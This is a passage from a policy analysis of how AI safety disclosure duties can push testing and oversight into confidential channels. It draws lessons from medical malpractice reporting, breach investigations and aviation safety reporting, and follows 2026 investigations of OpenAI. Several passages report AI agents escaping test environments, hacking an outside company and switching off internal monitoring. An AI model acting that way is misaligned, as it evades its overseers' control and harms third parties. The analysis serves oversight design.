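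Waters and Budetti (2004), in *The National Practitioner Data Bank*, see this as partly a benefit, because doctors had been settling some questionable claims for convenience. Maliha (2019), in *The Distortive Effect of the National Practitioner Data Bank*, is more critical and argues that fear of a report prolongs cases that both sides would otherwise settle. In one of Maliha's examples, a New Jersey case about a baby born with a permanently paralysed arm, the insurer wanted to settle, but one of the doctors resisted because she thought a report would keep her from getting hospital privileges and insurance. The court let the insurer settle anyway, but the dispute delayed payment to the family.

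Fewer settlements don't necessarily mean more public trials, since some patients drop their claims and receive nothing. A before-and-after comparison also can't rule out that other changes in malpractice law or insurance caused the drop. But the result is consistent with reporting requirements discouraging settlement. An AI law that required developers to report every settlement over a safety failure might similarly make them fight more weak claims.

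### How names and suspensions stayed out of the data bank

Doctors could also avoid a report when a case settled. Insurers had to report only practitioners named in the final settlement, so a patient could drop the doctor from the claim and leave the hospital as the only defendant, a practice known as the "corporate shield". According to Public Citizen, lawyers for the hospital that employed the doctor often requested this. In *Reported to the data bank?*, an article for clinicians, the lawyer Harriett Smalls advises doctors dismissed from a lawsuit to make sure their names don't appear in any later settlement.

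This is much closer to displacement, because the claim is paid but the record omits the doctor's part in it. Nobody knows how often this happened. *National Practitioner Data Bank* (2000), a review by GAO, Congress's audit office, found that the agency running the data bank had never managed to measure it. In 1998 the agency proposed that insurers report every practitioner who benefited from a payment, whether or not they were named. The health industry objected that this would interfere with settlement talks and be unfair to doctors whom no court had found liable, and the agency withdrew the proposal. Public Citizen petitioned the government to close the gap in 2014 and sued in 2016 to force an answer.

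The reporting gap still makes the data hard to interpret. Reports of malpractice payments for surgical errors that should never happen fell by about 4.1% a year between 2004 and 2025, according to *National Practitioner Data Bank malpractice payment reports related to surgical never events* (2026). Surgery may have become safer, but more surgeons also became hospital employees over the period, which made it easier to avoid a report by settling in the hospital's name alone.

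Hospitals must report to the National Practitioner Data Bank when they restrict a doctor's right to practise at the hospital for more than 30 days, so they can avoid a report by imposing a shorter restriction. Before the data bank opened, the US Public Health Service expected about 5,000 such reports a year and the American Medical Association expected up to 10,000. GAO found that fewer than 8,600 had arrived in total by the end of 1999, after nine years, and officials estimated that about 60% of hospitals had never sent one.

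According to a federally funded study cited in *Hospitals Drop the Ball on Physician Oversight* (Levine and Wolfe, 2009), hospitals imposed suspensions of less than 31 days to avoid having to report them. A medical board official also told Levine and Wolfe that some hospitals had doctors take a "leave of absence" instead.

This evidence supports some displacement but doesn't show how much. Officials told GAO that the early forecasts may have been too high, and that hospitals had begun to rely more on monitoring and training than on suspensions. Some hospitals may simply have broken the rule, since they faced no fine for failing to report. Records of how long every suspension lasted would help, because a large cluster at exactly 30 days would be hard to explain unless hospitals were avoiding the reporting requirement.

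### Data breaches and the missing written report

State laws require companies to notify people whose personal data has leaked, and lawsuits often follow these notices. Companies therefore tend to call a lawyer soon after discovering a breach, and the lawyer hires the technical investigators.

Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023), in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, interviewed more than sixty people, including lawyers, investigators, insurers and regulators. They found that lawyers often limited what investigators could tell the company's own technical staff. Some lawyers told investigators not to recommend improvements, because a plaintiff could use a recommendation to argue that the company's earlier security was inadequate. Lawyers also restricted who could read the final report, or asked for no written report.

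The company can then know less about the attack than it would have without the lawyers' precautions. If nobody writes down why the attack succeeded, the staff who have to prevent the next one must rely on conversations and memory, and regulators and insurers who later ask for a report can't get one.

Notification laws probably contribute to this practice by prompting lawsuits that might not otherwise have happened. But interviews can't separate that effect from the general fear of being sued, and the practice would make sense to a cautious lawyer even if customers had learned of the breach from the hackers. This is probably the most relevant of these cases for AI developers, because finding out how a model escaped from a test takes the same kind of technical investigation, and the answer is just as useful to plaintiffs.

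### When states and investors choose secrecy

Many treaties let a foreign investor bring a claim against a government before private arbitrators instead of the country's own courts. ICSID, the World Bank's arbitration centre, needs both sides' consent to publish the arbitrators' decision.

*Predictability versus Flexibility* (Hafner-Burton, Steinert-Threlkeld and Victor, 2016) uses a database of ICSID disputes to study when the parties keep outcomes secret. It argues that governments prefer secrecy when domestic politics pushes them to break their promises to investors, and that investors prefer secrecy when they will keep owning and running assets in the country after the dispute. An AI developer and an evaluator that hopes for more work could have a similar reason to keep a disagreement quiet, with or without a disclosure law.

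United Nations rules that took effect in April 2014 require open hearings and publication of the main documents, with exceptions for confidential information. They apply by default only to arbitrations that use the UN's own procedure and arise under treaties dated April 2014 or later. Most disputes had arisen under older treaties, for which the rules generally need the parties' agreement. Countries can extend the rules to their older treaties by joining a separate convention, but few have done so.

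Much arbitration stayed private because the drafters of the UN's 2014 rules left it out, not because disputes moved to avoid disclosure. The 2016 study examines who wants secrecy and doesn't test whether the rules moved any disputes. A researcher could test this by checking whether investors who had a choice of procedures avoided the UN's more often after 2014.

### Privilege and private contracts in AI

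Law firms advise companies to commission some AI audits and adversarial tests through lawyers so that legal privilege may protect the results, as they do for data breach investigations. There is no public evidence that a frontier developer has moved a routine safety test to its lawyers because of SB 53. A developer that did so would still have to publish a summary of any test in its safety framework, because SB 53 doesn't allow redactions for privilege. Exploratory tests and accident investigations are easier to keep privileged.

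Confidentiality clauses in employees' contracts predate the disclosure laws. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had pressed departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise the company, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI then dropped the practice. SB 53 now bars contracts that stop covered employees from using the law's confidential whistleblower channels. It doesn't give them a right to tell the press, so their warnings may reach only officials.

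Evaluators have commercial as well as contractual reasons to be discreet. CalMatters reports that Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October 2026 that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so that the companies keep working with them. An evaluator that disagrees with a developer's account of a test may therefore settle the matter in a private meeting.

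Arbitration clauses matter most in disputes with customers. OpenAI's terms have required arbitration for most American consumers' claims since 2023, well before SB 53. But these clauses don't bind state governments. At least eight states were already suing OpenAI over harm they say its chatbot did to users, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

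### How OpenAI's own account became evidence

The disputes over the summer's testing accidents began in public. On August 3, 2026, less than two weeks after OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face break-in, fifteen state attorneys general sent the company an open letter (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). They said that, "based on facts already in the public record", OpenAI might have broken state and federal law, and they told it to preserve its internal reviews and not to punish whistleblowers.

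They also asked OpenAI to stop all internal evaluations that prompt models to pursue advanced hacking until it could show that it ran them safely. The request is reasonable after a test has damaged another company. But a developer that has had a similar accident, unnoticed by outsiders, might conclude that disclosing it would put its testing programme at risk.

The Alabama Attorney General's Office followed with a subpoena on August 20. *Deceptive Trade Practices Act Investigation, Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) defines the incident partly by OpenAI's blog post, as it stood on August 6, and quotes the post in several of its sixteen requests. The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI* points out that lawyers specify a date like this when they expect a page to change.

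One request is for the name of every employee who has ever raised a concern about the safety or security of any model test. This could help investigators find witnesses OpenAI doesn't want them to meet. It could also discourage staff from putting concerns in writing, much as publication made newer members of the Federal Reserve's committee more cautious in debate. The states' demand that OpenAI protect whistleblowers reduces that risk but doesn't remove it, because some employees may not want to be witnesses at all.

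Alabama also required OpenAI to list any document it withheld as privileged, with the author, recipients, date, subject and legal basis. The state would therefore learn that an analysis existed and who had received it, even if the claim of privilege succeeded.

### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI around the end of September. He said his office was looking into cybersecurity incidents beyond the Hugging Face break-in (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). He sued on November 16. He accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and of unfair or fraudulent business practices (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). Those claims rest on general laws, and coverage of the case mentions none under SB 53. Bonta wants a judge to order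 changes at OpenAI and make it give up profits from the practices he calls risky.

*California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports that, according to Bonta's office, OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing but hasn't answered detailed questions about those incidents. Bonta alleges that the company responded to his subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. No court has tested the allegations. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company had published a detailed technical report and a separate independent report, notified affected organisations and would keep working with the attorney general.

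If Bonta's account is right, OpenAI published a good deal about the accident but withheld the underlying records. Outsiders can't tell whether privilege was the reason, since companies also resist subpoenas that they say are too broad or would expose trade secrets.

### The federal and European investigations

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, has been much less open than the states. It confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic but declined to say more, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms* reports that each subpoena ran to more than 50 pages and covered safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. The FTC also planned to question executives under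 oath, and Axios reported later that month that it had demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The FTC normally keeps such material confidential while it investigates.

European Commission officials said at the end of July that OpenAI and Anthropic had each confidentially informed them of incidents before these became public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that in October the Commission sent both companies formal requests for information about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor use of their models.

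On December 4, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. The companies may argue that the AI Act doesn't cover models still in testing. A Commission official told reporters that the Act applies once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, and a court may eventually have to decide.

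| Dispute | Public so far | Still confidential |
|---|---|---|
| Fifteen attorneys general | Their letter | Any private reply from OpenAI |
| Alabama | The full subpoena | What OpenAI handed over, including any names |
| California | The investigation, the lawsuit and OpenAI's general response | Most of OpenAI's records on the 80 or more incidents |
| FTC | That it is investigating and has issued subpoenas | The companies' documents and any testimony |
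| European Commission | That it sent requests, and their general subjects | The companies' replies |

### Did disclosure bring these disputes into the open?

This clearly happened in the United States. The fifteen attorneys general relied on public reports, Alabama quoted OpenAI's blog, and Bonta also used OpenAI's later publications. But OpenAI's disclosure was largely voluntary, and a company that publishes only because it is required to may behave differently.

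The disputes don't seem to have stopped OpenAI from publishing. It released its long account of the break-in six days after Alabama issued its subpoena. In late September it disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on websites run by two federal agencies, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. In early October it reported that agents inside the company had been able to switch off monitoring, and a month later it published research on why more capable models are harder to supervise. Bonta cited both findings against the company.

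OpenAI may have kept publishing because it expected the facts to come out anyway, or because it wanted people to hear its side of a public dispute. Neither reason would apply to a developer whose accident nobody else knows about. That developer's lawyers have probably noticed that OpenAI's candour gave prosecutors material for a lawsuit.

The California case could still become less public. Courts often let companies hand over sensitive documents on condition that the other side keeps them confidential, and if the case settled before trial, much of the evidence would never be presented in court. The terms of a settlement with the state would probably be public, since a judge would normally have to approve any order. But a company that OpenAI's agents hacked could settle its own claim confidentially, and outsiders might never learn of the dispute.

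## How does a move to confidential channels affect the credibility and value of oversight?

When a developer shares test results confidentially with a regulator or a hired reviewer, the public often hears only that the model passed. How much people learn from that depends mainly on what they know about the reviewer. But confidentiality can bring in information that nobody would have volunteered in public, as American aviation officials found in the 1970s.

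### What does "passed a confidential review" tell an outsider?

Suppose that 200 of every 1,000 new models are hazardous. A rigorous reviewer passes 10% of the hazardous models and 95% of the safe ones, while a lax reviewer passes all of them. All numbers in this example are illustrative.

The rigorous reviewer passes 20 hazardous models and 760 safe ones, so a model with its approval has a 2.6% chance of being hazardous. Approval from the lax reviewer leaves the chance at 20%, the same as before the review. If outsiders don't know which reviewer a developer used and consider each equally likely, the chance that an approved model is hazardous is 12.4%.

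A hospital that accepts a risk of up to 5% would therefore buy a model that it knew the rigorous reviewer had passed. If it didn't know which reviewer had passed the model, it would refuse, even though almost 88% of the models that passed are safe.

Publishing the full results would let others look for hazards the reviewer missed. If they found half of the 20 that the rigorous reviewer let through, the risk would fall from 2.6% to 1.3%. But most of the improvement, from 12.4% to 2.6%, comes from knowing that the reviewer is rigorous. Publication matters more when the reviewer misses a lot, or when customers need details that a pass alone doesn't give them, such as which kinds of attack the model resisted.

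People learn even less from an unknown reviewer's pass if developers can choose who reviews them. Suppose every developer with a hazardous model knows it is hazardous and goes to the lax reviewer, while the others choose at random. All 200 hazardous models then pass, along with 780 safe ones, so an approved model has a 20.4% chance of being hazardous and the approval is worthless as evidence of safety. This is a practical concern because *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that developers sometimes use outside evaluators without naming them.

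### Can a reviewer afford to give bad news?

Brundage and colleagues want independent auditors to examine AI companies' confidential information and publish their conclusions. They point out that making an auditor's fee independent of the result isn't enough, since the auditor may still worry about losing the next contract.

Other industries often consider an audit firm's independence at risk when one client supplies more than 10% or 15% of its fees. A specialist AI auditor could hardly stay below that limit because there are so few frontier developers. Many people qualified to audit them also own shares in AI companies. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly holding shares in the company they audit and require the rest of the team to disclose theirs. They also want researchers to find ways to pay auditors without making them depend on the companies they audit.

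Changing who pays would not remove all of the "soft pressure" that METR's Rif Saurous described to California senators, because a reviewer that charges nothing still needs the company to give it access. His remark shows that evaluators feel this pressure, but it isn't evidence that METR has ever softened a finding. In November 2026, according to CalMatters, a panel appointed by California's governor suggested that the state consider choosing which auditor does each evaluation. In the example above, that would stop developers with hazardous models from all going to the lax reviewer.

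Government reviewers don't depend on fees, but they may face political pressure. Outsiders may also know even less about how they work. The US government, for instance, has withheld the framework it uses to review new models. Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors under public supervision, partly because governments struggle to recruit and keep enough experts.

*The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) calls independence and resources the two central challenges for evaluating AI. Even an independent regulator would in practice be a lax reviewer if it had too few staff to read what it received.

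### How much can the reviewer see?

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides a reviewer's access into three parts: access to the model, information about it, and time. With "black-box" access, the reviewer can only send the model questions and read its answers. "Grey-box" access adds some of the model's internal workings, such as the probabilities it gives to possible next words. "White-box" access covers all of the internal workings and lets the reviewer retrain the model.

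Limited access makes even an honest, skilled reviewer more likely to miss a dangerous ability. If the rigorous reviewer in the example missed half of the hazardous models instead of a tenth, a model it passed would have an 11.6% chance of being hazardous. That is almost as high as the chance when it is unknown whether the reviewer was rigorous or lax.

Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and the UK's AISI had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The evaluators may not have missed anything, but readers who know how long they had can judge how much weight to give the results.

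Deeper access creates risks for developers. An evaluator could use the probabilities a model gives to possible next words to work out its size and design, and an evaluator that works for several companies might carry one company's methods to another. Charnock and colleagues think developers can probably manage these risks with measures that other industries already use, such as temporary accounts and supervised reading rooms.

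A good argument for confidentiality is that a reviewer who has promised to keep secrets can examine material that no company would publish. A confidential review with deep access may therefore find more than the public could find in a system card.

Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" to show how much confidence an audit justifies. They stress that their cost estimates are very uncertain.

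| Level | What the auditor does | What it could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Tests one system, usually for a few weeks, and largely trusts what the company says | Differences between company documents and actual practice; undisclosed systems | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Spends months repeating some of the company's own tests and interviewing staff | Problems in areas it didn't sample; secret training runs | $1 million or more |
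| AAL-3 | Monitors the whole company for years with white-box access | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Monitors continuously, checks the hardware and assumes the company may cheat | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

In January 2026, auditors could carry out only first-level audits. Brundage and colleagues thought second-level audits would be possible by mid-2026 if companies invested in them, and recommended them as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. A $1 million audit would cost a company with $500 million in revenue 0.2% of that revenue.

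METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk has been counted among the first AAL-1 audits. Such an audit can catch obvious mistakes, but it can't rule out that a company is hiding something. A statement that a model "passed an independent audit" without giving the audit's level may therefore reassure people more than it should.

A correct finding about one model can also mislead people about the company. An auditor could have approved every model OpenAI was selling in July 2026 without looking at the internal prototype mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in. Brundage and colleagues want audit reports to list anything the auditor didn't examine and explain why. They think the auditor should count it against a company if it refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors do.

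### Can outsiders judge a reviewer's methods and record?

Publishing a reviewer's methods helps outsiders judge its work, but full disclosure can spoil the test. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) points out that evaluators and developers each need to keep secrets from the other. A developer that sees the questions could train its model on them. For this reason, evaluators tested OpenAI's o3 model on only the "semi-private" questions of the ARC-AGI benchmark and withheld the fully private set.

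A reviewer can avoid much of this problem by publishing in advance what it will measure and what result would count as a failure, while keeping the questions secret. Brundage and colleagues recommend registering evaluation plans in this way and keeping records detailed enough for an oversight body to check the work later.

Developers could also submit one version of a model for review and sell another. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving each version an arbitrary identification number. Customers could then check that they were using the version the reviewer tested, and the number would reveal nothing about the model's design.

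A reviewer can also earn trust by publishing how many models it has failed, even if it doesn't name them. In the example, the rigorous reviewer fails 22% of models and the lax one fails none, so a single failure would prove that a reviewer was rigorous. Someone who initially thought a reviewer was equally likely to be rigorous or lax would put the chance that it was rigorous at only 8% after seeing it pass ten models in a row.

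Real reviewers are harder to judge, since a lax one could occasionally fail a model to appear strict. Developers also fix problems during a review, so a rigorous reviewer might eventually pass every model. The number of models that failed at first would be more useful than a count of final verdicts.

According to Brundage and colleagues, pre-release tests by the British and American government institutes found safety problems that developers then fixed. Those fixes are a benefit of confidential testing, regardless of what the public hears about it.

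Outsiders can also learn about a reviewer from its mistakes, but only if someone discovers them. Ho and colleagues describe a law school that nearly bought an AI system under a licence forbidding any "test or review" of it. The school got the restriction removed at the last minute. Customers who accept such terms can't easily find out that a reviewer approved a bad product.

### Do people report more when they are protected?

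On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles Airport flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident in the same place. NASA's *ASRS*, a paper on confidential reporting, explains that the United pilots reported the incident to their company's internal programme, which warned the airline's other pilots, but there was no system for warning anyone else.

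The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a national reporting programme in 1975. Pilots didn't trust the FAA, which could also suspend their licences. According to General Aviation News (2012), the FAA received no reports.

In April 1976 the FAA handed the job of collecting safety reports to NASA, which had no power to punish pilots. The new Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) received 1,464 reports in its first three months and sent out 130 safety bulletins, according to its first quarterly report, *NASA aviation safety reporting system*. Its designers had expected about 2,000 reports a year and got more than 5,000, according to *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980). The system received 106,087 reports in 2023.

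NASA removes the names from each report and destroys the original. NASA says the system has never revealed a reporter's identity. Pilots who report their own mistakes also get some protection from punishment. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* sets out the terms, under which the FAA may still find that a pilot broke a rule but won't impose a fine or suspension if:

- the violation was accidental;
- it didn't involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence;
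- the FAA hasn't found the pilot in violation in the previous five years;
- the pilot sent NASA a report within ten days.

The rise from no reports to more than 1,400 in three months is strong evidence that people report more to an organisation they trust. It can't show how much each part of the new system mattered, because pilots' organisations also began recommending the programme when NASA took over.

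In 1979 the FAA's head, Langhorne Bond, proposed removing the protection from punishment while keeping reports anonymous. He said the protection had prevented 116 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, when the FAA completed 324. Congressman John Burton replied that about 28% of the blocked cases had failed because the FAA didn't check with NASA in time, and another 40% involved faults in FAA equipment or procedures.

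The two sides reached a compromise under which a report protected only the person who filed it, instead of everyone involved in the incident. The number of reports still grew enormously over the following decades, so the broader protection doesn't seem to have been essential. The comparison is rough, though, because online filing later made reporting easier and NASA now also receives reports through airlines' own programmes.

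It is also hard to say how much safer the reports made flying. They led to some clear improvements, such as resurfacing a runway that became dangerously slippery in the rain. But Bond said the FAA already knew about most of the problems, and nobody seems to have a good estimate of how many accidents the system has prevented. A rising number of reports doesn't mean flying has become more dangerous, since NASA warns that voluntary reports aren't a representative sample of what happens in the air.

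### How far does the aviation example apply to AI?

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) keeps the reporter's identity secret but makes many of the reported problems public. Anyone can search its online database, although AOPA, a pilots' association, said in 2018 that only about 7% of reports appeared there. By contrast, the public can't read California's summaries of risk from internal AI models, even with the company's name removed.

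Removing names would work less well for AI than for aviation. Pilots' organisations agreed to support the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) after its managers removed references to particular airlines and aircraft models from the database. Because there are only a few frontier developers, compared with thousands of pilots, a useful description of what went wrong could easily identify the company.

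The pilots' experience is most relevant to a developer's employees, who might admit to setting up a test badly if they knew they wouldn't be punished. It is much less relevant to whether a company would admit that its new model is hazardous, because a company has more to lose. NASA itself warns that organisations may be tempted to suppress safety information that makes them look bad.

ASRS also added a confidential channel while still requiring pilots and airlines to file the reports that other rules demanded, and the scheme's protection did not cover accidents. The example therefore supports adding confidential reporting to a duty to publish, but not replacing that duty with it.

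Another episode in aviation shows what can go wrong when the public relies on an agency's summary. In 1981 the government fired three-quarters of the country's air traffic controllers after a strike. For several years afterwards, the FAA cited falling numbers of near-collisions as a sign that flying was still safe. In January 1985 its new head, Donald Engen, released a report that put the number at 299 in 1984, down from 568 in 1980, according to the Los Angeles Times (1985).

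That same week, a consumer group released original reports it had obtained from three of the FAA's nine regions under the Freedom of Information Act. According to *Aviation Safety* (Moore, 1987), a report for Congress, they showed that the FAA had left a significant number of incidents out of its database. The FAA then raised its figures from 286 to 475 for 1983 and from 299 to 589 for 1984, and the data no longer showed a fall.

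The FAA may not have meant to mislead anyone. Moore explains that the agency counted a near-collision only after inspectors had investigated it, and that some reports were never investigated or never reached headquarters. But the FAA corrected its figures only after outsiders had seen the original reports. No consumer group could check California's annual summary of AI incidents this way, because the state's public-records law exempts the underlying reports.

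### When does a duty to publish do more good than harm?

A disclosure duty makes more results public but may reduce the number of tests, since developers can often choose whether to test. Whether the duty does more good than harm depends on how many tests developers skip because of it and how useful those tests would have been.

Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that without a duty developers test 90 out of 100 models and publish 36 of the results, while with a duty they test only 70 but publish all 70 results. Let *a* be the average value of running a test, which comes mainly from developers repairing what they find, and *b* the extra value of publishing a result. The duty adds 34 published results but loses 20 tests, so it does more good than harm when 34*b* is greater than 20*a*, which means publishing a result must add more than about 59% as much value as running the test.

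Suppose developers may report some results to a regulator in confidence, and they run 15 of the 20 lost tests on those terms. Let *r* be the extra value of each confidential report. The duty now prevents only five tests, and it does more good than harm when 34*b* + 15*r* > 5*a*. If the regulator never reads the reports, *r* is zero, but *b* still has to be only about 15% of *a*. In this example, most of the benefit of a confidential channel comes from keeping developers testing, provided they fix the problems they find.

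Developers could also use the channel for results they would otherwise have published. The last row of the table shows what happens if they do this with ten results.

| Rule | Tests run | Results published | Confidential reports | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No duty | 90 | 36 | 0 | 90*a* + 36*b* |
| Duty to publish | 70 | 70 | 0 | 70*a* + 70*b* |
| Duty with a confidential channel | 85 | 70 | 15 | 85*a* + 70*b* + 15*r* |
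| Same, but ten published results move to the channel | 85 | 60 | 25 | 85*a* + 60*b* + 25*r* |

Compared with a duty that has no confidential channel, the last arrangement gains 15 tests and 25 confidential reports but loses ten published results. It is still better if 15*a* + 25*r* > 10*b*, where *a* is the value of running a test, *r* the value of a confidential report, and *b* the value of publishing a result. If the reports are worth nothing, it is better as long as publishing a result is worth less than one and a half times as much as running the test.

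The value of a confidential report depends on who receives it. It may be close to zero if an office files it but can't check it, as could happen in California. It should be higher in the EU, where officials can order a new test. If the public also has good reason to trust the regulator's judgement, a confidential report can provide some of the benefit of publication.

These averages can hide a serious problem, because the tests that developers drop may be the ones most likely to find something wrong. Suppose 18 of the 90 models that developers test when they have no duty to disclose results are hazardous. If every test on a hazardous model reveals the hazard and developers publish only good results, they know about all 18 hazards and the public knows about none.

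If the disclosure duty leads developers to drop 20 tests at random, they miss about four of the 18 hazards, and the public learns about the other 14. But if developers suspect which models are hazardous, 12 of the 20 dropped tests might be on those models. Developers and the public would then both learn about only six hazards.

If only hazards matter, and telling the public about one is worth as much as finding it, the total value is 18 without a disclosure duty. With the duty, it rises to 28 if developers drop tests at random, but falls to 12 if they mostly drop tests on hazardous models. The duty would look worthwhile under the simple formula in both cases, because 34 is more than 20.

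The calculation also leaves out the cost of testing and the harm that a published result might do, for example by helping an attacker.

### Which of these numbers are known for AI?

Researchers have counted how many developers publish test results, but not how many tests developers run. Nobody has estimated how many tests disclosure laws have deterred, and the number could be zero.

The only evidence on the value of running a test or publishing its result comes from individual examples, such as the problems developers fixed after government testing, or CAISI's critical report on DeepSeek's V4 Pro. These examples don't give an average value for *a* or *b*, and people who disagree about how dangerous AI is would probably choose very different numbers.

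Outsiders have the most difficulty judging the value of confidential reports, because they may never learn whether an official challenged a developer over something in a report.

Reviewers' error rates would be easier to measure. A government could give reviewers a mix of sound models and models with planted faults, without saying which were which. It could then publish how many faults each reviewer found and how many sound models each wrongly failed. This would give outsiders the numbers they need to interpret a pass, and no developer would have to reveal anything about its own models.

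Whether a disclosure duty is worthwhile depends most on how many tests it deters. If publishing a result is worth as much as running a test, the duty in the first example does more good than harm as long as it deters fewer than 27 of the 90 tests. If publishing is worth only a quarter as much, the duty can deter no more than ten.

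## Which rules keep testing and oversight from moving out of view?

A developer that wants to keep a bad result from the public can skip the test, keep the model in-house, pick a lenient reviewer or redact the finding. Lawmakers and researchers have proposed rules against each of these tactics, and some of those rules are already law. Nobody has measured how well any of them works for frontier AI, so the only evidence comes from other fields.

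| Rule | What it should prevent | Status in early December 2026 | Evidence of its effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required testing | Avoiding bad results by not testing | Law in the EU; proposed in California and Massachusetts | None for frontier AI |
| Duties that cover internal models | Keeping a model in-house to avoid publishing | Confidential summaries are law in California and start in New York and Illinois in 2027; public reports proposed in Massachusetts | None |
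| Independent evaluators | Choosing easy tests or summarising them too kindly | Yearly compliance audits are law in Illinois from 2028; outside testing of models is a proposal | New York City's hiring audits, which few employers published |
| Full results for officials, summaries for the public | Withholding everything because part is dangerous | Partly law in the EU and the three states | None |
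| Notice of tests and reasons for redactions | Hiding that a result exists | Reasons are law in California; notice of every test is a proposal | Registration of drug trials |
| Protection for researchers and whistleblowers | Silencing people who know about a danger | Law in California for some employees; a proposal for outside AI researchers | Confidential reporting by pilots |
| Protection for companies that audit themselves | Avoiding written findings for fear of punishment | Environmental law in many US states | Mixed |

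### Requiring the test

A duty to test removes the advantage of not knowing the results. In the earlier pricing example, a developer that had to publish any test results earned 5 more by not testing, so an expected fine above 5 for skipping the test would make testing the better choice.

The EU already requires developers to test models with systemic risk, and California may follow. In November 2026 the state released *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a report written by a state agency with advice from four outside experts. The report recommends that companies undergo independent safety testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). It also recommends that the state set baseline standards, which SB 53 leaves to the companies.

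These are only recommendations, and legislators can't introduce bills before they return on December 7. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra told CalMatters he would move quickly on incident reporting and powers to shut down dangerous models, but he didn't mention required testing in that promise.

A developer could meet a testing requirement with a test that is almost impossible to fail. The state could prevent this by prescribing the tests, but CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) points out that it is hard to build evaluations that measure what their designers want, and that experts disagree about which risks matter most. A test written into law could also become useless within a year as models improve. It seems better for the law to specify the question, such as whether a model can help a beginner make a biological weapon, and let an independent evaluator choose how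 to answer it.

### Covering models that stay inside the company

The Massachusetts Senate has gone furthest in trying to stop developers from avoiding publication by keeping a model in-house. Its *Senate No. 3224* (2026), an amendment to an economic development bill, would require large frontier developers to publish a risk report and update it at least every 180 days. The report would have to cover any internally deployed model that is materially more capable than everything the developer has released.

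For each type of catastrophic risk, the developer would have to summarise its tests, describe its safeguards and assess the danger that remains. It would have to give enough evidence for a reasonable person to reach a similar conclusion. A developer that hadn't tested its models would struggle to do this, so the reporting requirement would, in effect, require testing too.

The risk report would probably have had to cover the OpenAI prototype mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in, if it was materially more capable than the company's released models. But the public might not have learned about it for almost six months, because a developer could start using a model the day after publishing one report and not mention it until the next. A developer could also argue that a model still in testing was not yet "deployed" internally, or that a specialised model was no more capable overall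 than its public ones.

The amendment became part of Section 164 of the bill that the Senate passed on July 24, 2026, but it isn't law. The House had passed its own version by 148 votes to 2, with no frontier AI provisions (Mendelsohn, 2026, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*). Six legislators have been trying to reconcile the two versions since July 30. As of December 3 they hadn't agreed, and a House negotiator said lawmakers might not finish all twelve bills being reconciled. The bill dies unless both chambers pass a final version by January 5, 2027.

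Ryan (2026) reports in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* that Governor Maura Healey would also have to accept the provision, which wasn't in her original proposal. Anthropic calls it the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country. OpenAI prefers the Illinois law and says that frequent reviews would delay cybersecurity models that could protect people from the risks lawmakers fear.

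That objection has some force, since reviewers take up the time of engineers who prepare releases. But the amendment schedules the reviews by date and doesn't make a developer wait for one before releasing a model. Ryan reports that the state couldn't use the findings to halt development.

A more serious drawback is that competitors and hostile governments can learn from public reports on unreleased models what a developer has and whether it is worth stealing. The amendment lets developers redact information for security and to protect trade secrets, which reduces this risk but gives them another way to withhold a bad result.

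### Who checks the developer's work?

An independent evaluator could choose harder tests than the developer would and disagree with its summary of the results.

California has begun to regulate evaluators before requiring anyone to hire them. On September 9, 2026, Newsom signed two laws:

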